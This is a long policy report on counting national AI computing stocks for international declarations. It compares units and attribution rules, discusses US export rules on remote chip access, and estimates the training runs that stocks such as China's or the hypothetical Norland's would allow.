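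The 16-bit figure of 1.61 million H100e also fits the outside evidence. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million includes about 1 million that Chinese users reach remotely in other countries. Excluding those leaves 1.8 million, about 13% above the official figure. The match may be partly luck, because the published summaries don't state whether officials counted smuggled chips or chips waiting for installation. They also don't state whether officials used dense rates. If officials instead added up the doubled rates that manufacturers advertise for tables with many zeros, the true figure could be as low as 0.8 million.

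The precision can also change from one year's report to the next. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous edition of the same annual report, put China's computing capacity at 280 EFLOP/s. That figure was for 32-bit operations and covered computing in general, while the later one was for 16-bit operations and covered only AI computing. The almost sixfold difference between them therefore doesn't measure a year's growth in capacity.

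Even figures for AI computing alone are hard to combine into a time series. A deputy industry minister put the total at 788 EFLOP/s in June 2025, according to Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). The National Data Administration's figure for the end of the year was twice that. CGTN (2026) reported a total of 1,880 EFLOP/s at 16 bits by the end of March 2026, a rise of only 18% in three months. Capacity may have doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grown more slowly, but the June figure came from a different part of the government, which may have counted different things.

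Later announcements also omit the precision. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report on a Chinese computing conference, gives 2,592 EFLOP/s for the end of September 2026. This would be about 2.6 million H100e at 16 bits, or about 1.3 million at 8 bits, which is less than China apparently had nine months earlier.

Private analysts give somewhat different totals. According to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expect 2,576.5 EFLOP/s for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025. That implies about 1,370 EFLOP/s for 2025, 14% less than the official 1,590. The official total for September had already passed their forecast for the whole year.

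The Chinese government doesn't seem to obtain its total by monitoring alone. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reported at the end of 2025 that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS. If that figure is also at 16 bits, it was 54% of the published total. CGTN's figure for the following March was 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 73%. Officials presumably estimate the rest or collect it through surveys. Even a government that wanted to declare its whole stock honestly would have to estimate some of it.

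### From peak rate to useful work

All four units describe chips' theoretical peak performance. In practice, chips fall short of that peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Even in favourable benchmarks that Blablová and Rahman cite, where the H100 only multiplied large tables of 16-bit numbers, it reached 700 to 750 trillion operations per second, or 70 to 75% of its peak. They also estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 593 trillion, or around 80% of its peak. They base this on a finding by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the chip had about 60% of the H100's performance.

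The Ascend estimate may be too high, because Blablová and Rahman calculated it as 60% of the H100's peak rate. If DeepSeek was comparing the Ascend with the speed an H100 actually achieves, the result would be 420 to 450 trillion operations per second, which is less than 60% of the Ascend's own peak. A planner converting Chinese chips into H100e would need to know which comparison DeepSeek had made.

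Large training runs also depend on the links between chips. The chips divide the work and constantly exchange results, so slow links leave all of them idle part of the time. In Nvidia's current racks, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes per second to chips outside it. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It connects 384 in one system at about 400 gigabytes per second each and plans systems of 8,192, though distant chips in these will have to share slower connections. H100e totals do not account for these links, so the H800, whose links were deliberately slowed, still counts as one full H100.

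The total also leaves out how a country distributes its chips. Training a large model from scratch requires a cluster of around 10,000 chips, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report from the Chinese state research institute CAICT. A much smaller centre is enough to adapt a small model or run a finished one. The report also finds that utilisation varies widely across China's AI computing centres, particularly among those whose construction was led by local governments or state investment bodies. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips in China at the end of 2025. A thousand scattered centres could have the same total capacity as those clusters but be unable to train a leading model.

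Software can affect a chip's output more than any of the hardware specifications. The research company SemiAnalysis ran two programs for serving AI models on the same Nvidia rack, with each user receiving about 35 tokens per second. One produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than the difference in H100e between a B300 and an H100. An operator could switch programs without changing anything that an inspector would count.

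Huawei's software is the main reason to expect its chips to perform worse than their H100e figures suggest. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Those chips had almost no practical value for that task at that time. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve as more Chinese companies work with it. That would make the same declared stock more useful even if no chips were added.

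### Choosing a unit for the purpose

Inspectors need a count of chips by type because they can check it against racks, serial numbers and delivery records, which they can't do with a figure for operations per second. A single count of all types together is the most misleading option for judging capability, as the shipments from Broadcom and Huawei show.

Total dense operations per second at a stated precision is the best of the four units for estimating what a country could train. H100e is equally good if everyone uses the same conversion. The main risk is that two governments quote different precisions, or that both leave the precision out. TPP reduces that risk and works well for deciding whether an individual chip needs a licence. But it is a poor guide to how many AI systems a country could run because, like H100e, it ignores memory. Memory bandwidth would be a better single figure for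 that purpose, although arithmetic becomes the limit when enough users share a chip.

The two governments could use more than one unit. If they declared the number of chips of each type, anyone could calculate the other totals from a table of specifications. They would need to agree on that table in advance, just as START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Some entries would need negotiation, especially those for Chinese chips. ChinaTalk counts a Huawei Ascend 910B as 0.34 H100e, while the specifications in Blablová and Rahman imply 0.38. For the roughly 600,000 910Bs that ChinaTalk estimates China has acquired, the difference is about 26,000 H100e, which is small compared with the fourfold range in published estimates of China's total. An extra column for memory bandwidth would show how 1.5 million H20s differ from 224,000 H100s, which have the same total operations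 per second.

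## Which chips belong to a state

Two governments that have agreed on a unit still have to agree on whose chips each of them counts. Missile launchers rarely raised this problem, but an AI chip can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and work for a developer in a third. A declaration could assign it by any of three rules:

- Under a territory rule, a state counts every AI chip inside its borders, whoever owns or uses it.
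- Under an ownership rule, it counts every chip that belongs to its government or to a company with its headquarters there, wherever the chip is.
- Under an access rule, it counts every chip that its developers can use, including those they rent abroad, and leaves out chips at home that foreigners rent.

Under a territory or ownership rule, each chip belongs to one state, so honest declarations from every country would add up to the world's stock. Declarations based on access could add up to more than that, because a cloud company can offer the same chips to customers in several countries. ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably use some of the capacity it credits to China. An access rule would also have to specify whether it covers only capacity under contract on a given day or everything that developers could rent.

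The gap between territory and ownership also appears elsewhere in the AI supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) map the whole chain and link nine positions in it to companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one to activity on Swiss soil. They link one position to companies headquartered in Vietnam and four to activity there. They warn that neither kind of link shows that the government controls the activity.

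### Hard cases

| Case | Territory rule | Ownership rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's site in the UAE | UAE | United States | The customers' countries |
| Chinese firm renting American-owned chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Chips in a warehouse | Country where the warehouse is | Owner's country | Nobody until someone installs them |
| Announced site without chips | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
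| Military supercomputer at home | The state | The state | The state, though perhaps only its armed forces |

Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia largely because of American law. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule was not explicit about whether it covered renting out the chips' computing power. Companies built data centres in Southeast Asia to sell that service, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

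The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips, Malaysia, the United States and China could each declare them under a different rule.

A declaration that left out rented chips would have missed some of the hardware behind China's best models. A rival might ignore these chips because their owner or the owner's government can end the lease. In April 2026, ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in moving data over long distances. Seven months later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* described rented chips as capacity that Chinese labs were already using for their most advanced work. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly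 of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Those labs can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

In the Gulf case, two governments have some control over the same site. G42, an Emirati company, is to build a large campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. The UAE could cut off the electricity, and the United States could stop chip deliveries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), advanced chips bound for the UAE have needed an American licence since November 2026 unless only preapproved companies take part. Crediting the campus to either country alone would overstate what that country could do with it if the other objected.

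Stored chips can be numerous enough to change a national total. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had allowed some H200 imports but had not approved them on a large scale. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, so this stockpile equals about a third of the capacity that ChinaTalk places inside China. Hong Kong is Chinese territory but has its own customs service, so even the territory rule would need a clause about it. Norland's hypothetical declaration covered only powered-on chips, so a similar declaration would omit the entire stockpile, even though the owner might be able to get the chips running within months.

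A clause that exempts military sites would hide dedicated military machines, but the declared total would still include military work done on commercial clouds, mixed in with everything else. The American government uses El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to simulate nuclear weapons. It has over 43,000 AMD accelerators, each about as fast as an H100 at 8 bits. Together they make up only around 0.3% of the capacity in the United States, so leaving them out would barely change the total. Armed forces also rent from ordinary cloud companies, and the Pentagon has had contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022.

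### China's total under each rule

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count separates four ways Chinese developers get computing capacity, so readers can apply different rules for which chips belong to China. The figure for smuggled chips relies on press reports and simulation, and the figure for remote access is the least certain of the four.

| Route | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
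| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The lower and upper bounds for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. This is too wide for a 90% interval unless the four estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a rough calculation would put the total between 2.2 and 4 million. The errors may even partly cancel out, because a chip shipped to Malaysia could be either smuggled or installed in a data centre that rents to Chinese firms, and counting it in the wrong category doesn't change the total.

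Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's numbers give nearly the same share when counted the same way. The table below starts with that count and adds one group at a time, as a share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

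| Chips counted | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Adding other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips (the territory rule) | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Adding remote access (the access rule) | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The share more than doubles even though no chips are transferred. A full ownership total would fall between the last two rows, because ChinaTalk's remote-access list includes some clusters that Chinese companies built abroad and may own.

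Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts capacity by location and puts about 10% of the capacity supplied since 2022 in China. This is close to the 9.1% in the table, and closer still with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, which raises the total inside China to about 2 million H100e. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the location data run to June 2026, half a year beyond the ownership data, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. The newsletter also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number, so declaring the number of chips instead of their capacity would have nearly doubled its share.

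An older figure by location, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, is higher at 15%, but it is China's share of the clusters in Epoch AI's dataset, not of all chips sold. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in that dataset as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

The choice of rule matters much less for the American share. According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers alone held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is close to the United States' 72% share by location. But the choice still changes the ratio between the two countries by a factor of roughly two. Those five companies owned about 14 times as much capacity as all Chinese companies, while the United States had about seven times as much as China by location. American officials who wanted to emphasize their country's lead would prefer the ownership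 figure, as would Chinese officials who wanted to object to that lead.

### Planned sites and the UAE's 23 million

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely repeated ranking, places the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and China seventh with 400,000. The UAE's figure can't describe working chips, because it exceeds the capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The ranking also lists just over 188,000 AI chips for the UAE, which works out to about 123 H100e per chip, compared with about 2.5 for Nvidia's GB200.

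Planned sites explain nearly all of it. The ranking draws on Epoch AI's dataset of AI clusters, which includes announced projects and labels them as planned. Two such entries are for Abu Dhabi:

20 million H100e (5-gigawatt campus, planned for 2030) + 2.5 million H100e (Stargate UAE Phase 2, planned for 2029) = 22.5 million H100e

The 5-gigawatt campus project and the 1-gigawatt Stargate site together make up 97% of the UAE's total. Epoch AI marks both figures as very rough estimates, based on power capacity and the expected completion date. The ranking probably also counts part of the campus twice, because the dataset describes the Stargate site as part of the larger project.

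Other countries rose for the same reason. One planned site accounts for all of South Korea's 5.1 million, and three planned entries account for about 7.1 million of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million. China fell because outsiders know little about its future projects. When Federal Reserve staff charted the same dataset, they put planned clusters in a separate panel and left China out of that panel for lack of information.

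A state could produce the same effect deliberately. If declarations could include "capacity under development", a government could add a few gigawatts of announced projects and appear to have overtaken a rival that reported only running chips. Plans are useful for a rival to know, but a declaration should list them separately, with a date.

### What governments know about their own stocks

Most AI chips belong to companies, so a government would have to get figures from them before it could declare a national stock. Google alone holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total and about five times what Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese companies. Google's own TPUs make up almost 4 million of that. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, so a government that surveyed only developers would miss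 the capacity that cloud companies kept or rented to other customers.

The American government began building a way to ask. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data centre with fast links between them and a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. In H100s, that is:

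10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips at 8 bits

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips at 16 bits

The order did not specify a precision, so the threshold could mean either. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and covered clusters a company planned to acquire within six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the US government doesn't appear to have created a similar duty since.

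Even with the rule in force, the reports would not have covered the whole national stock. A company with twenty separate clusters of 40,000 H100s would have held 800,000 chips and had nothing to report. The high threshold suited the rule's purpose, which was to find sites that could train very powerful models. To declare its national stock, the government would need a much lower threshold or a sampling survey of smaller sites.

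China's government has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its national platform monitors only part of the capacity it reports. Malaysia's government may soon know more about the chips in its country than either of them. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

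Access is hardest to measure, even for a government with legal power over the cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to check who their customers were, but never put it into effect.

### The American rule on remote access

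In November 2026 the United States added an access rule to its export law. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the rule in a statement dated 15 November. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by remotely using data centres in other countries. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

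The main provision applies to anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre and knows that it provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The supplier then needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the usual export-control measure. Using the H100's 16-bit figure:

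12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

This is less than a sixtieth of the smallest cluster that companies would have had to report under the 2023 order. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources or workloads. The rule covers access through an intermediary, and it can apply to chips that a foreign data centre already holds if the operator starts using them for a Chinese customer. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

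The rule does not define "remote access", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips for this purpose. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule, Global Times (2026) reported.

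American export law now attributes chips by location, ownership and use. It requires licences for shipments to particular places, and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Licence requirements also depend on ownership. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is. Since November, the requirements have also depended on use. American officials evidently found that neither location nor ownership alone covered everything they wanted to control, and a planner reading a declaration would have the same problem.

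The rule has large gaps as a source of numbers. ChinaTalk points out that it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm can still rent chips in Virginia without a licence. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see. A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of many unconnected operators. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) had warned in February that companies could evade such thresholds by splitting work into small rentals, and that catching them would require cloud companies to monitor lawful customers more closely.

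The rule does create some new records. Exporters must report monthly on chips they send without a licence to American-headquartered companies in the five newly listed countries, and suppliers are expected to keep evidence of data centres' checks on their customers. If BIS enforces these duties, the American government could have better information about American companies' new chips in Johor than about those in Virginia.

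The effect on China's total is hard to predict. ChinaTalk now estimates that remote access makes up about a fifth of China's capacity. Its April estimate was more than a third, but it has since rebuilt its model. Counting only capacity suited to training the most advanced models raises the current share to a third. Strict enforcement could remove much of this remote capacity from a total based on access without changing the total based on territory.

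### Several lines instead of one total

Norland used the territory rule when it declared 1.25 million H100e. Inspectors can check that figure most easily, because every chip in it is somewhere Norland can let them visit. But Sudmark also wants to know what Norland's developers can use. Norland could help by adding four lines, with invented figures here:

| Line | H100e |
|---|---|
| A. Chips on Norland's territory | 1,250,000 |
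| B. Part of A that foreign companies own | 200,000 |
| C. Part of A that foreign customers rent | 50,000 |
| D. Chips abroad that Norland's companies own and use | 100,000 |
| E. Chips abroad that Norland's developers rent from others | 350,000 |

Sudmark could then work out the other totals itself:

Ownership: A − B + D = 1,150,000 H100e

Access: A − C + D + E = 1,650,000 H100e

The access total is over 40% higher than the ownership total. Sudmark could compare lines D and E with declarations from the countries where those chips are located, if those countries made any. Norland's government would have to ask its own companies for the line E figures, and a company that was renting chips without the necessary foreign licence would have a good reason to leave them off the form.

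## How large a training run a national stock would permit

Once a unit and a counting rule are agreed, Sudmark can use Norland's figure to calculate the largest training run those chips could finish in a given time. The calculation rearranges the earlier formula for training time. It is harder to judge how many of the chips Norland could use to train one model.

### The formula and one worked run

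training computation = number of chips × peak rate of each × utilisation × time

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 produced Grok 4, a model that the American company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 20 times the figure for GPT-4. Other developers may well have done larger runs since, as the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and companies have published few details of their newest runs. The existing estimates are also rough. For Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but calls the figure speculative and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

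Suppose a developer wants to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days on H100s, using 16-bit numbers and achieving 40% utilisation. Each chip would contribute:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The developer would therefore need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 160,000 H100s

This fits what outsiders know about xAI. Its main site at the time, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the capacity of about 200,000 H100s from February 2025, according to Epoch AI. It could have finished such a run in about two and a half months.

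The answer moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Change | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160,000 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 80,000 |
| 15% utilisation | 430,000 |
| 10% utilisation | 650,000 |
| 270 days instead of 90 | 54,000 |

The low utilisation figures are realistic for some work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for the main training of Chinese models on H800s, and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the graded results. During that stage the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Some developers already train with 8-bit numbers, as the Chinese company MiniMax did for its M2 model.

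Nvidia has published a more favourable result for its newer GB300 chips. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian technology news report, describes a test in which 12,288 of them trained a model with 2 trillion weights, each running at 1,060 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 61,000 GB300s for 90 days. Those chips count as roughly 150,000 H100e, so the simple formula's estimate is close to this result. But speed varied with text length in Nvidia's smaller test on 512 chips, from 1,258 trillion operations per second per chip with short texts to 883 trillion with very long ones. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software changes raised Nvidia's training speed by 20 to 85% on the same hardware in the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

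### How long a run can last

A government could compensate for a small stock by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts too early spends months working with old ones. If they improve together by a factor of g each year, the value of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to:

L ÷ gᴸ

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that each year training methods improve threefold and chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. Together these make g about 4.05, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median is the same, with a range of about 6 to 14 months. If an embargo or a treaty limit kept a state from getting better chips, only its methods would improve. It would then lose less by starting early, and its best length would be about 11 months.

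Planners can therefore use nine months as a rough maximum length for a training run. They should not assume the stock will stay fixed over that time, because Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips to a run that has already started.

### The run against national stocks

The table applies the 90-day calculation to the stocks from the previous sections. The figure for the American stock is 72% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

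| Stock | H100e | Share needed for a Grok 4-sized run | Largest 90-day run on paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by territory | 14.4 million | 1% | 4.4 × 10²⁸ |
| China, by access | 2.84 million | 6% | 8.7 × 10²⁷ |
| China, by territory | 1.82 million | 9% | 5.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Norland, by territory | 1.25 million | 13% | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

All of them could repeat the run many times, so these totals reveal little about who could have built Grok 4. A rival would learn more from a smaller stock. For example, a country with 50,000 H100e would need nearly ten months for the same run, which is already too long for a run to make sense.

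The totals also become more informative as runs grow. A run five times larger, which the trend predicts for mid-2026, would need about 800,000 H100s. That is under 6% of the American stock but 45% of the chips in China. Epoch AI projected, when it launched its database of large data centres, that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk finds in China today.

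Chinese developers also train on rented chips abroad, though, so the total stock on China's territory does not strictly limit the size of their training runs. They have a strong reason to rent abroad. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of China's main AI conference, reports that practitioners described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones.

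### Why chips don't simply add up

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China already has enough chips to build leading AI. He reasons that AI work divides easily among many processors, so a country with weaker chips could use four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes this argument and objects that a single total is an incomplete measure.

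Nvidia's engineers give one reason to side with ChinaTalk. Most leading models now consist of many "experts", or blocks of weights, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. The experts sit on different chips, and Nvidia explains that at every layer the chips must send each token to the right experts and collect the results before starting the next layer. Small delays add up, and eventually adding chips no longer makes the run faster.

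Published tests show efficient scaling only at moderate cluster sizes. When Nvidia tripled its GB300 cluster from 4,096 chips to 12,288, the larger cluster ran at 98.2% of the ideal speed. The largest system in the latest MLPerf round had 10,240 chips. Developers train on larger clusters than these but rarely publish how efficient those clusters are.

Combining different types of chips in one run is another obstacle. In an ordinary run, all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next, so slow chips hold up fast ones unless the software gives them less work. Chips from different makers also need different software. By ChinaTalk's count, about half the computing capacity inside China comes from Chinese-designed chips and the rest from foreign ones. If Chinese developers could not combine the two halves, the largest run they could do would fall from 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to about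 2.8 × 10²⁷. Even a run that used only the domestic half would have to combine different types of chips.

Chinese developers may be getting better at using the domestic half. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so the run would have needed 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every weight were used for every token. If the model used the same share of its weights per token as DeepSeek-V3, the run would have needed only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at 20% utilisation, 50,000 chips as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C could finish the smaller run in about a month. Meituan's claim is plausible on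 these numbers, but the company has not named the chip maker and nobody outside it has confirmed the claim.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

If Norland kept its 1.25 million H100e at 125 sites of 10,000 each, one site alone would take four years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A single site with the whole stock would take less than two weeks.

There is a similar contrast between two real sites, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second large site, in Memphis. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, except for the training times, which assume 40% utilisation at 16 bits.

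| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2026 | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Chips | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Time for a Grok 4-sized run | 6 months | 13 days |
| Projected capacity | 141,000 H100e in early 2028 | 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027 |

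Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and each H100e there requires around two and a half times as much power and money. Six months is also optimistic, because Huawei's software probably keeps utilisation below 40% and the site's capacity is split among three buildings in two zones. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them. Horinger's largest building has around 40,000 H100e and would need a full year to complete the training run alone.

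The United States hosts seven or eight times as much computing capacity as China, but Colossus 2 is almost fourteen times the size of Horinger. If Horinger is typical of China's biggest sites, the American advantage in single large runs is about twice the advantage in total capacity. But outsiders know less about Chinese sites than American ones, and may have missed a larger one in China.

### Training across several sites

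A country with scattered chips could try to link its sites, but distance is the main problem. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre. In a model with 60 layers, sending tokens to experts and back would take at least 240 trips per round of training, counting both the predictions and the adjustments to the weights. Over 2,000 kilometres, the chips would spend at least 2.4 seconds per round waiting for signals.

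Developers can avoid most of these trips by putting a complete copy of the model at each site. Each copy trains on different data, and the sites combine their adjustments once per round. For a model with a trillion weights stored in 16 bits, each site must still send about 2 terabytes per round, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a terabit per second. Sites can exchange adjustments less often, but then the copies diverge and the model may learn less from the same computation.

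Some companies already work this way, at least over short distances. Oracle offers a cluster of up to 800,000 Nvidia chips spread across several data centres within a 2-kilometre radius, according to TechRadar's *Oracle has just unveiled the "largest AI supercomputer in the world"*. Google goes further, and Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) left it out when they ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single training cluster, describing it as the master of training across several data centres.

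China has made the boldest claim, for a research network it opened in December 2025 that connects 40 cities with a stated 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, as Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports. Introl sells data centre services, and its figure deserves caution. It implies a loss of only 2%, and Nvidia lost nearly that much just by tripling the number of chips in one cluster. A rival would be unwise to treat China's sites as one machine on this evidence, or to assume that only the largest site counts.

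### How developers divide their chips

Even well-connected chips are usually in use for other work. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity that five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100e running worldwide.

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of running capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
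| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

SpaceXAI had the least capacity of the five, yet it had carried out the largest known training run earlier that year. A developer that commits most of its chips to one model can carry out a larger run than a developer that has more chips but divides them among many projects.

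Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the computing capacity then running. That share depends on how long companies take to install new chips. If they take six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e were running and the five used slightly over half. Epoch AI thinks less than half is more likely. Much of the rest serves other purposes. Google assigns about half of its AI capacity to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its own to choose which posts and ads to show users.

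OpenAI devotes about half of its chips to research, and only a small part of that half goes into finished models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to know its methods work before it pays for a long run.

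If OpenAI's proportions stayed the same in 2025, final training runs took up about 5% of its capacity on average. A rival that estimated the size of OpenAI's next training run from its total capacity would therefore badly overestimate it in a normal year. In an emergency, a government could free chips for a larger run by ordering its companies to stop experiments and turn away customers, though the order would be expensive and very visible.

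### What Sudmark could rule out

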